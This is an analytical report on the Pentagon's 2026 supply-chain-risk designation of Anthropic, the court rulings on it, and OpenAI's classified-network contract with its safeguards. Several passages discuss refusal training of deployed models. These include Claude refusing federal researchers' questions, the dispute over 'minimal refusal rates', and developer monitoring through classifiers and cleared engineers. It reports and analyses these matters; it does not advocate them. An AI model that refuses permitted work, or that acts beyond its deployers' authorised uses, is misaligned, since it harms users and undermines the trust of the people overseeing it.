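Anthropic's main remaining power is to train the model before delivery. It could teach Claude Gov to decline requests to pick out demonstrators from phone records. But a refusal broad enough to stop those requests might also block a legitimate search for a foreign spy's contacts. If the Pentagon found this problem in its own tests, it could reject the model or ask Anthropic to remove the refusal.

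The government's complaints came to include training. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future version in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". Anthropic answered that the Pentagon tests every version before using it, and that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms. The government did not persuade the district court, having offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. The court added that many defense technology suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update.

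The appeals judges in Washington took the worry more seriously. Before the hearing, they ordered both sides to address how Claude operates after the Pentagon deploys it. In September 2026, a 2–1 majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national security functions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority considered training that prevents Claude from performing certain tasks to be "manipulating" it, whatever the company's motive.

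This makes refusal training legally risky, even when the company is open about it and means well. A developer could reduce the risk by telling the Pentagon exactly what its model will refuse and writing those refusals into the contract, since the majority was concerned about functions the Pentagon considers contractually authorized. But the safety team would then need the Pentagon to agree to a safeguard meant to restrain it.

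Anthropic can also withhold a new model. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model it was making available for defensive cybersecurity work. It briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and later gave government partners access. News reports cited by the district court said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos weeks after the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply chain risk. A capable new model gives its developer some bargaining power. But the analyst's installed copy of Claude would work as well next year as it does now, and would become less appealing only as competing models improved.

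Anthropic can decline to renew its agreements with the Pentagon or with partners such as Palantir. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree. Such help would have protected military users from suddenly losing service, but offering it gave up the leverage that a sudden exit might have provided.

Anthropic may not be entirely free to refuse to supply the military, either. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the company's restrictions. The act lets the government direct companies to supply goods and services for national defense. Hegseth chose the supply chain designation instead, so whether the act would have allowed him to force Anthropic was not tested.

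## The Pentagon's penalties against Anthropic and the court rulings

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms in February 2026. Within a week, the government ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products and declared it a supply chain risk under two laws. A trial court in California struck down one designation in August and ruled strongly in Anthropic's favor on free speech. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September, so Anthropic still lost its place in the Pentagon's supply chain.

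### The January strategy and the February deadline

In an AI strategy issued on January 9, 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The D.C. Circuit later quoted this passage in its *Order* (2026), an early ruling in Anthropic's case.

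The Pentagon had already asked Anthropic for such a clause in the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The strategy extended the demand to every supplier, which presumably gave Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, less room to make an exception for one of them.

Amodei defended his two remaining restrictions on different grounds, according to the record of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The argument against mass surveillance of Americans was mostly about the law. Anthropic said that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On lethal autonomous warfare, the company said Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could be so grave.

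The emails between Amodei and Michael stayed polite, but both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay in which he called for "bright red lines" on these subjects, and he discussed them with the New York Times on February 12. News reports quoted Hegseth saying that the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". The two courts later disagreed about whether the government had penalized Anthropic for its refusal or for the publicity.

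At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or invoke the Defense Production Act. It is hard to see how both threats could be justified, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

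### The penalties

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban applied even to Amazon, which sells access to Claude and supplies the Pentagon with cloud services.

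Hegseth wrote that Anthropic would continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. A developer already has little power to stop its service on a classified network, and in this case the government also claimed the right to decide when the developer could stop supplying it.

Other agencies complied quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the Treasury announced it was ending all use of it, and the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that, if the penalties stood, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars of its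 total 2026 revenue.

The formal paperwork began the next business day, March 2, when Michael wrote his four-page risk memorandum. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here". The talks failed, and on March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all of the department's systems within 180 days.

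### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, after a 2010 Senate report warned that global supply chains had left the Pentagon open to attack. Section 3252 allows the Secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Before doing so, the Secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must explain to Congress which ones the department considered.

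The second statute, section 4713 of Title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and federal agencies generally can use it. It refers to the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The government must normally notify the supplier and let it respond, but Hegseth used the statute's shortened procedure for urgent national security cases.

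Congress assigned challenges to section 4713 exclusions to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit). On March 9, Anthropic filed a petition there and also sued in a federal trial court in California over the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's post. As a result, different judges considered nearly the same facts under different definitions of a supply chain risk.

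### The first rulings

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with Anthropic. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the government from enforcing Trump's order, Hegseth's post or the section 3252 designation while the case continued. But she wrote that it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to another supplier. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

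On April 8, however, three D.C. Circuit judges declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They did not decide the legal questions, which they called "novel and difficult." Instead they compared the harm to each side, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict. The judges did not want to force the Pentagon to keep dealing with a supplier whose chief executive had accused it of lying.

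The D.C. Circuit also doubted how much harm Anthropic was suffering. Amodei had said publicly that the designation would not affect the vast majority of customers, and had told employees that Claude was now second in the app store. Still, the judges accepted that Anthropic might lose significant money it could never recover, so they scheduled a hearing for May 19.

From April onward, the Pentagon could therefore exclude Anthropic from its supply chain under one law, while an injunction blocked the other designation and the government-wide ban. Contractors could use Claude in work for customers other than the Pentagon.

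### The August judgment for Anthropic

Lin issued her final judgment on August 27. She decided the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered.

Lin's main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the penalties would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the penalties. For the last point, Lin relied heavily on the officials' words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had complained in his memorandum of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

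The government then had to prove that it would have imposed the penalties anyway. Its lawyers argued that a silent refusal would have created the same risk. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had kept similar restrictions for two years while the Pentagon praised its work and cleared it for Top Secret projects. The lawyers had also said the Pentagon feared secret tampering whatever the contract said. If so, signing would not have removed the risk, which makes it harder to believe that Anthropic was penalized for refusing to sign.

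Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic the fair process that the Fifth Amendment guarantees. A company has a right to this process if the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal entitlement, such as the right to be considered for government contracts. The D.C. Circuit had applied this rule nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, a company that the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. Officials should have told Anthropic their reasons and let it respond before imposing the penalties. A response could have made a difference, because Anthropic could readily have shown that it had no way to disable a deployed model.

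Lin concluded that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert acts such as inserting malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees without discussing any milder option. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all business with the company.

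Anthropic lost outright on its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its technology. The district court held that Anthropic had cited procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly lacked the authority. Lin still blocked the agencies from carrying out the order because of its retaliatory purpose and the lack of process. A similar order might well survive if a president had a better reason for it and heard from the company first.

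### The September ruling for the Pentagon

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Trump appointed both, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* noted in April.

Most of the disagreement with Lin comes from the wording of the two laws. The majority interpreted "otherwise manipulate" as covering anyone who arranges, operates or controls a product. On this reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes from the company's later petition. So the majority did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile, and did not reject Lin's conclusion that the company wasn't. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented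 because she thought section 4713 also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was at stake. The law firm Steptoe reports that the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a federal agency, presumably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that Anthropic had asserted that a potential Pentagon operation would violate its terms.

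Neither piece of evidence seems very strong. Another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, objects in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. If the operation was the one in the California record, no one in that case disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it. But a court deciding only whether a fear was reasonable can accept evidence that would not prove the fear correct.

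The majority also excused the Pentagon's failure to follow the statute's procedures, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin had rejected a similar argument in California, because even a determined official might change course after learning that his information is wrong. Requiring officials to hear from a company first would offer little protection if the requirement applied only to those who were still undecided.

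On speech, the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the designation and that its public advocacy had played no part. Both courts may be partly right. The refusal plainly caused the break, since Hegseth had set a deadline for accepting the term. The publicity may explain why the government went on to cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies and from contractors' unrelated business. The California case concerned those wider measures, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

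### The rehearing request and the removal of Claude

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026).

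The government opposed Anthropic's request for rehearing on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is surprising because the ruling could apply to any supplier whose terms the Pentagon dislikes. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are limited evidence, and full appeals courts rarely rehear cases.

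Meanwhile, the Pentagon was removing Claude. The 180-day period in the March order ended on September 1, shortly before Michael said the move to other models was mostly complete. Mondaq gives September 30 as the department's deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activity. The Pentagon had asked contractors to certify that they were not using the company's products. Contractors do not have to remove Claude from their Pentagon work until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, so it may have remained in some of their products longer.

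### What a supplier is and isn't entitled to

Neither court gave developers a right to have their usage terms accepted. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, which Anthropic never disputed. She based her ruling on the right to be considered for government work on the same footing as other companies, not on a right to keep a contract, and left open whether Anthropic had any property interest in its existing agreements. Under her reasoning, Anthropic would have had few grounds to object if the Pentagon had only declined to renew. A developer whose contract the government breaks has separate but limited remedies.

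Under Lin's judgment, a chief executive can tell voters and Congress what the military wanted and why the company refused, and officials may not punish the company for saying so. This could matter a great deal when nearly everything else about a deployment is secret. Thirty-eight people working in AI told the court that the penalties would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

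However, the First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. The judgment gives safety researchers no right to criticize a military contract and keep their jobs, let alone to see how analysts use the model.

The protection is also much less secure than Lin's forceful language suggests. Other courts do not have to follow a trial court's decision, and the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's speech and process claims on largely the same facts. The Pentagon could use section 4713 alone next time. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may let agencies use a law traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against American companies whose restrictions conflict with the agencies' operational needs.

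A chief executive can still refuse to sign, but the company could lose more than one contract. An excluded developer also loses the military work it does as a subcontractor to companies such as Palantir. Directors willing to give up a $200 million agreement might hesitate to give up the subcontracting work as well. Other suppliers may take the threat of exclusion into account even if the Pentagon never carries it out again.

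### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's best argument rests on democratic accountability, and it does not require Anthropic to be a saboteur or even unreasonable. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces through Senate-confirmed officials. Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance and can change them. If those laws permit a use, a company that forbids it is substituting the judgment of unelected executives, such as Amodei, for that of people whom the public can remove from office.

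The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made this case to the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute argues that only officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how the country fights a war. It adds that a supplier able to withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology can create an operational risk without intending sabotage.

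A commander also needs to know before an operation that a tool will be available for every lawful order. If each supplier wrote its own limits, officers would have to work out which model allowed which task, often from vague terms such as "mass surveillance". Other suppliers might also choose less modest limits than Anthropic's. For example, an owner with strong views about a foreign war could forbid the military to use a model against one side, and people who are glad that Anthropic refused might object to that.

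Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. His defenders can reply that Anthropic was not making a military decision, since a company that declines to sell something leaves the buyer free to buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The elected government would still decide whether to conduct the surveillance, but it would have to do so without Claude.

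This reply was weaker in early 2026 than it is now. Claude was then reportedly the only leading model on the classified networks, and replacing it took more than six months. Eight companies have since signed up for classified work, so one supplier's refusal is now closer to an inconvenience. But the Pentagon's freedom to use other suppliers also leaves it free to drop Anthropic. The reply is therefore an argument against the blacklisting, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon should have accepted the two restrictions.

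The government answered that choosing another vendor would not keep Claude out of products that its contractors supply. Lin noted that Michael had not raised this problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules appear to provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors. She also held the Pentagon to the conditions that Congress had put in section 3252. Those conditions are part of democratic control too, and the Pentagon never gave Congress the explanation of milder options that the law required.

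A different reply is that "lawful" permits more than most people would expect. The analyst's file of phone locations is an example, because much surveillance law predates machines that could sort through so much data. Under an all-lawful-uses clause, the supplier accepts any use the law has failed to address. In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers will usually decide first what is lawful, and their decision will often be final, because people who don't know they are being watched can't challenge the surveillance in court.

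Congress should close the gap. Companies can't make law, and Anthropic's terms wouldn't close the gap anyway, because the analyst could run the same file through a competitor's model. Anthropic could only keep its own product out of such work and tell the public why. Doing so takes no decision away from elected officials and may help them, since legislators are unlikely to fix a gap they have never heard of.

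The restriction on autonomous weapons is easier to defend. Here Anthropic was mainly warning that Claude would make mistakes, and manufacturers routinely say what their products are unfit for. The Pentagon could run its own tests, conclude that Anthropic was too cautious, and buy a different model. But discouraging the warning would be unwise, because the developer's safety team may know about failures that the Pentagon's tests missed.

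## OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

On February 27, 2026, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI signed an agreement to put its models on classified networks. It said it had kept the two limits that Anthropic refused to drop, added a third against high-stakes automated decisions, and obtained better ways to enforce all of them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the next day, describes how the deployment would work and quotes a few paragraphs of the contract, which is not public in full.

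The quoted paragraphs cover only what the Pentagon may use the system for. The safety stack, the cleared staff and the right to terminate appear only in OpenAI's description, so outsiders can't check how the contract words them, or whether it mentions them.

### Five terms and the powers they would give

The table below matches each term to one of the four powers. OpenAI hasn't said who would use most of them, so the third column is partly inference.

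| Published term | Power it would give | Who would probably use it | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | To review beforehand, by ruling out some kinds of use | Policy and government-business staff, during negotiations | Who operates the cloud and who may enter it |
| Full discretion over the safety stack | To change how the model behaves | The safety team | Whether the Pentagon must accept a change, and how soon |
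| Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates | To see a use | Whoever reads the flags | Whether staff can read flags and logs, and whether a flag blocks a request |
| Cleared engineers, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" | To see a use, and perhaps to advise on it | Those engineers and researchers | How many there are, whom they report to, and whether they can halt a use |
| Termination if the Pentagon breaks the terms | To stop the service | Presumably the chief executive | The notice period, who decides that there was a breach, and whether OpenAI can cut off one user |

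The cloud-only term keeps OpenAI's models off "edge" systems, which in the military can include aircraft and drones. OpenAI argues that its models therefore cannot power fully autonomous weapons, but this is only partly convincing. A drone that must act without a radio link needs a model on board, but a model in a data center could still choose targets for weapons that have one. The term also does not limit surveillance, because an analyst with a file of phone locations would be using the model in the cloud anyway.

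Discretion over the safety stack could matter much more. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the government would not force the company to make the model comply if it refused a task. He also said that OpenAI would decide which models to deploy and where. With these rights, the safety team could train the model to decline the analyst's request without asking the Pentagon first.

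However, the contract lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, and the published paragraphs don't cover what happens when the model refuses a lawful request. This omission became more serious in September, when the D.C. Circuit accepted that a developer could "manipulate" a model by training it not to perform certain tasks. An explicit contractual right to refuse would help OpenAI answer a charge of manipulation. If the right exists only in a blog post and in what Altman told his staff, the Pentagon could argue that it had paid for a model that does whatever the law allows.

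OpenAI's boldest claim is that the deployment will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. Anthropic told the courts that it could not do any of this. If OpenAI can read its classifiers' output from a classified network, it has the power that Anthropic most clearly lacked.

One reason to be cautious about this claim is that OpenAI was describing a system it still had to build, as Fortune (2026) noted, and it has not published any results from it. OpenAI also said that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. The blogger thezvi disputed that at the time in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, writing that Anthropic had classifiers and forward-deployed engineers who could monitor queries. If so, Anthropic's case suggests that a developer can have both classifiers and cleared engineers and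 still not know, as a company, how the military uses its model.

By July, OpenAI itself was less confident. Its principles for national security work, published that month, refer to "highly sensitive environments where our visibility may appropriately be limited", which presumably include secret military networks. It is hard to see how OpenAI could independently verify that nobody has crossed a red line if its visibility is limited.

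The provision for engineers is the best-documented term, because a released contract paper mentions them. The Intercept reports that the February 27 amendment assigns them to help government employees set up and use the system. They would therefore see some real uses, but their job is to make the system work for the customer. The safety researchers are supposed to be "in the loop", which could mean anything from approving a deployment to answering an engineer's occasional question. A clearance alone would not let them read an analyst's prompts.

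The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight" that might answer many of these questions, but the government blacked out all of it. None of the released papers for Google or xAI has such a section. However, the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so this doesn't show that OpenAI got more than they did.

On termination, OpenAI says only that it could end the contract if the Pentagon violated it, "as with any contract", and that it doesn't expect this to happen. OpenAI would first have to learn of a violation, which would depend on the classifiers and the engineers. It would then have to persuade the Pentagon, or eventually a court, that the use broke the terms. Ending the whole agreement over one analyst's request would be so drastic that an executive might prefer to let a minor breach pass. A right to suspend one user or one type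 of task would be easier to use, but OpenAI has not mentioned one.

### What "all lawful purposes" does to the other sentences

The contract's first sentence allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. Most of the later sentences refer to what the law or the Pentagon's own policy already requires, although they read like exceptions.

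OpenAI's public red line is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract is narrower, barring the system from independently directing such weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires human control, the prohibition does not apply. The rule on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a human's approval under those authorities.

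The contract also cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and says that AI in these weapons must go through rigorous testing before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, read this as a description of the directive that adds no new obligation. That may be too dismissive, because courts usually try to give every sentence of a contract some effect, and a sentence saying that any use "must undergo" testing seems to impose an obligation. But it requires only testing, so a weapon that passed could still operate without a human deciding each attack.

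The original surveillance language had a similar weakness. It required the handling of private information for intelligence to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, and with several surveillance and intelligence laws and orders. It also banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", which arguably allowed monitoring under any constraint, however loose. People outside the United States got even less protection. Goldman reports that staff heard foreign surveillance had been the most difficult part of the deal for OpenAI's leadership, although the leaders seemed to accept that national security officers can't do their jobs without it.

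The agreement's clearest gap was commercial data. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune that AI analysis of legally bought data could amount to mass surveillance, much the same point Amodei had made. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* gives the example of an AI that searches a large database of messages and assigns every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. The essay argues that this would be lawful and that nothing known about OpenAI's contract would prevent it. The location request in its original form would probably have been permitted too.

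Several legal experts thought the agreement did little to restrict the Pentagon beyond requiring it to obey the law. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Howard and Versweyveld that the only real additional restriction was obeying Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change whenever it wants. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department attorney, increasingly thought that OpenAI had agreed to no substantive restrictions. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, publicly described the published language as "all lawful use" followed by "window dressing". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with Gao.

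These critics had seen only excerpts of the contract, and OpenAI can fairly say that it never relied on contract language alone, since its post describes technical safeguards, staff and existing law as further layers of protection. But the safeguards need a standard for what to block. If the contract permits a use, an OpenAI employee who blocks it is enforcing a company preference, which is close to what the Pentagon accused Anthropic of doing.

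### The additions of March 2

OpenAI changed the contract within three days. The new language says that, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence says the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal information.

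The new sentences are an improvement and probably cover the location request, because an analyst who uses bought phone records to list Americans at two demonstrations is deliberately tracking them. OpenAI's new wording doesn't contain the word "mass", so it no longer matters whether one analyst working with one file counts as mass surveillance. On this point, it is stricter than the limit Anthropic was defending.

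The Pentagon could reply that the addition begins with "consistent with applicable laws" and therefore forbids only unlawful surveillance. This reading would be strained, because buying the data is generally legal and there would have been little reason to name commercial data in a sentence that covered only illegal conduct. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are a bigger loophole. An analyst who collected data on thousands of Americans while looking for a foreign agent's contacts could say that tracking them was not the purpose. It is also possible that nobody checked whose phones were in the file.

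OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. This promise isn't in the quoted contract language, and its scope is unclear. It covers the NSA, but it may not cover the analyst in the example, whose military intelligence office might belong to an armed service or a combatant command.

The additions did not strengthen the sentence on weapons. Gold (2026), in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, points out that the language Altman posted did not mention autonomous weapons. Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, said publicly that she wanted "independent legal counsel" to analyze the new terms. She later reposted analyses on both sides, including one that called the terms "weasel language". Her public request for counsel suggests that she either had not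 seen the full contract or did not trust the company's reading of it.

The Pentagon also planned a working group of AI developers, cloud companies and its own policy and operational staff, and OpenAI said it would take part. The group could discuss whether a whole category of use, such as analyzing commercial location data, is acceptable. OpenAI describes it as a forum for dialogue, so its members would presumably have no power to refuse a use.

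### Whether the contract freezes today's law

As a further reason to trust the contract, OpenAI wrote in its post that the agreement refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon would therefore have to follow the current standards even if the rules later changed. Many of the contract's limits depend on law and policy. Without that wording, the Pentagon could loosen the weapons restriction by revising its own directive.

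Someone asked Altman online which provision did this. Katrina Mulligan, who leads national security work at OpenAI for Government, replied by quoting the published paragraph on weapons. When the questioner asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or the law at the time of use, Mulligan answered that "we intended it to mean" the law at signing.

A company's intention doesn't settle what a contract means, and the wording of this one suggests that later changes in the law would apply. Howard and Versweyveld argue that a promise to act lawfully ordinarily refers to the law at the time of the act. Parties who want only the law on the signing date to govern can add a "freezing clause". These clauses appear mainly in international investment agreements, and the published text doesn't contain one. They accept that an unpublished part might, but they would find it odd for OpenAI to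 hide the language that best supports its claim.

They also cite more than a century of Supreme Court decisions. In 1871, a railroad gave a couple named Mottley free lifetime travel to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Court held in 1911 that the railroad no longer had to honor the promise. *United States v. Winstar* (1996) arose after Congress abolished the favorable accounting treatment that federal regulators had promised to banks that took over failing ones. The Court said the government keeps its power to change the law even when it has signed a contract.

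The cases are less decisive than the wording. In the Mottleys' case, a new law prohibited what the contract promised, whereas OpenAI is worried about a new law or policy that permits something its contract was supposed to rule out. A contract can forbid what the law allows, and Anthropic was asking for that kind of term. The banks in *Winstar* won their claim that the government had broken its promise, so a promise about future rules can be worth money even though it can't stop Congress from changing them. A well-drafted clause could therefore have given OpenAI some of the protection it described.

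The published clauses don't tie the most important limits to the rules as they stood on a particular date. The contract cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, January 25, 2023, so OpenAI can reasonably argue that the testing rule stays as it was in that version. But the sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The year in "FISA Act of 1978" doesn't specify a version either, because it is part of the ordinary name of a surveillance law that Congress has amended many times. If the Pentagon dropped a requirement for human control next year, the contract's ban would probably become narrower too.

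The March additions are less exposed to this problem because they state the forbidden conduct directly. The limit on deliberately tracking Americans should therefore survive a change in surveillance policy. OpenAI could have written the weapons limit the same way, but it is unclear whether the company asked to.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon apparently wanted a model that seldom refused. The government released a version of the contract, numbered P00003, in The Intercept's lawsuit. It lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI had to deliver, and defines them as models that are designed for national security uses and have "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

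The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. When it asked whether this one was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed it was the signed and executed version. The outlet then contacted OpenAI. Within hours of the confirmation, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard it because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the government would provide the correct one, but gave no definite date.

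OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans denied that the company had ever agreed to such language. He said that the document looked like an earlier draft, and that the Pentagon had since removed the phrase at OpenAI's request. A Pentagon spokesperson said only that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, promised a full account of how the mistake had happened and then stopped replying. The executed text does not appear to have been released since.

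OpenAI's account is plausible, since contract drafts get mixed up and the Pentagon supports its version. The February 6 signature is harder to explain, although it may refer to a later draft with the same number. The February 27 amendment has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government has redacted everything under it. Releasing that passage would probably settle the dispute.

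Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also mean something milder, such as the reduced refusals that Anthropic built into Claude Gov. On either reading, a delivery requirement would have undermined the discretion OpenAI claims over its safety stack, because every new refusal the safety team added would have moved the product further from what OpenAI had promised.

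### Who decided inside OpenAI

Altman appears to have led the decision, and he made it quickly. On the evening of February 26, he told staff in a memo that the company's main red lines were mass surveillance, autonomous lethal weapons and high-stakes automated decisions without a human in the loop. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was already insisting that OpenAI allow its models to be used for all lawful purposes. The next afternoon, Altman told a staff meeting that an agreement was emerging, and he announced it a few hours later.

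Mulligan and Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, also spoke at that meeting. In this report's terms, they belong to the government-business and policy staff. Goldman's account doesn't mention anyone from the safety team speaking. Safety staff may well have helped design the safeguards, but it isn't clear whether any of them had to approve the contract, or who formally approved it.

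OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has four members and can halt the release of a new AI system that it finds unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, leads it. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require safety decisions to come before financial ones. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company and may attend all meetings of the for-profit board as an observer.

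There appears to be no public account of the committee reviewing the Pentagon agreement, though it may have done so privately. Its known power is over the release of new systems, and OpenAI could argue that supplying an existing model to another customer is not a release. If that is right, the committee's power, which is OpenAI's strongest internal check, would not have covered one of the company's most sensitive deployments.

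Employees objected after the signing, when they had less influence. One of them told Gold that many felt the company had rushed such an important contract. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote publicly that he didn't think the deal was worth it, though he later said he was proud to work somewhere that let people speak their minds. Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The surveillance additions came during this criticism, so public pressure from staff and outsiders may have achieved more than any formal review.

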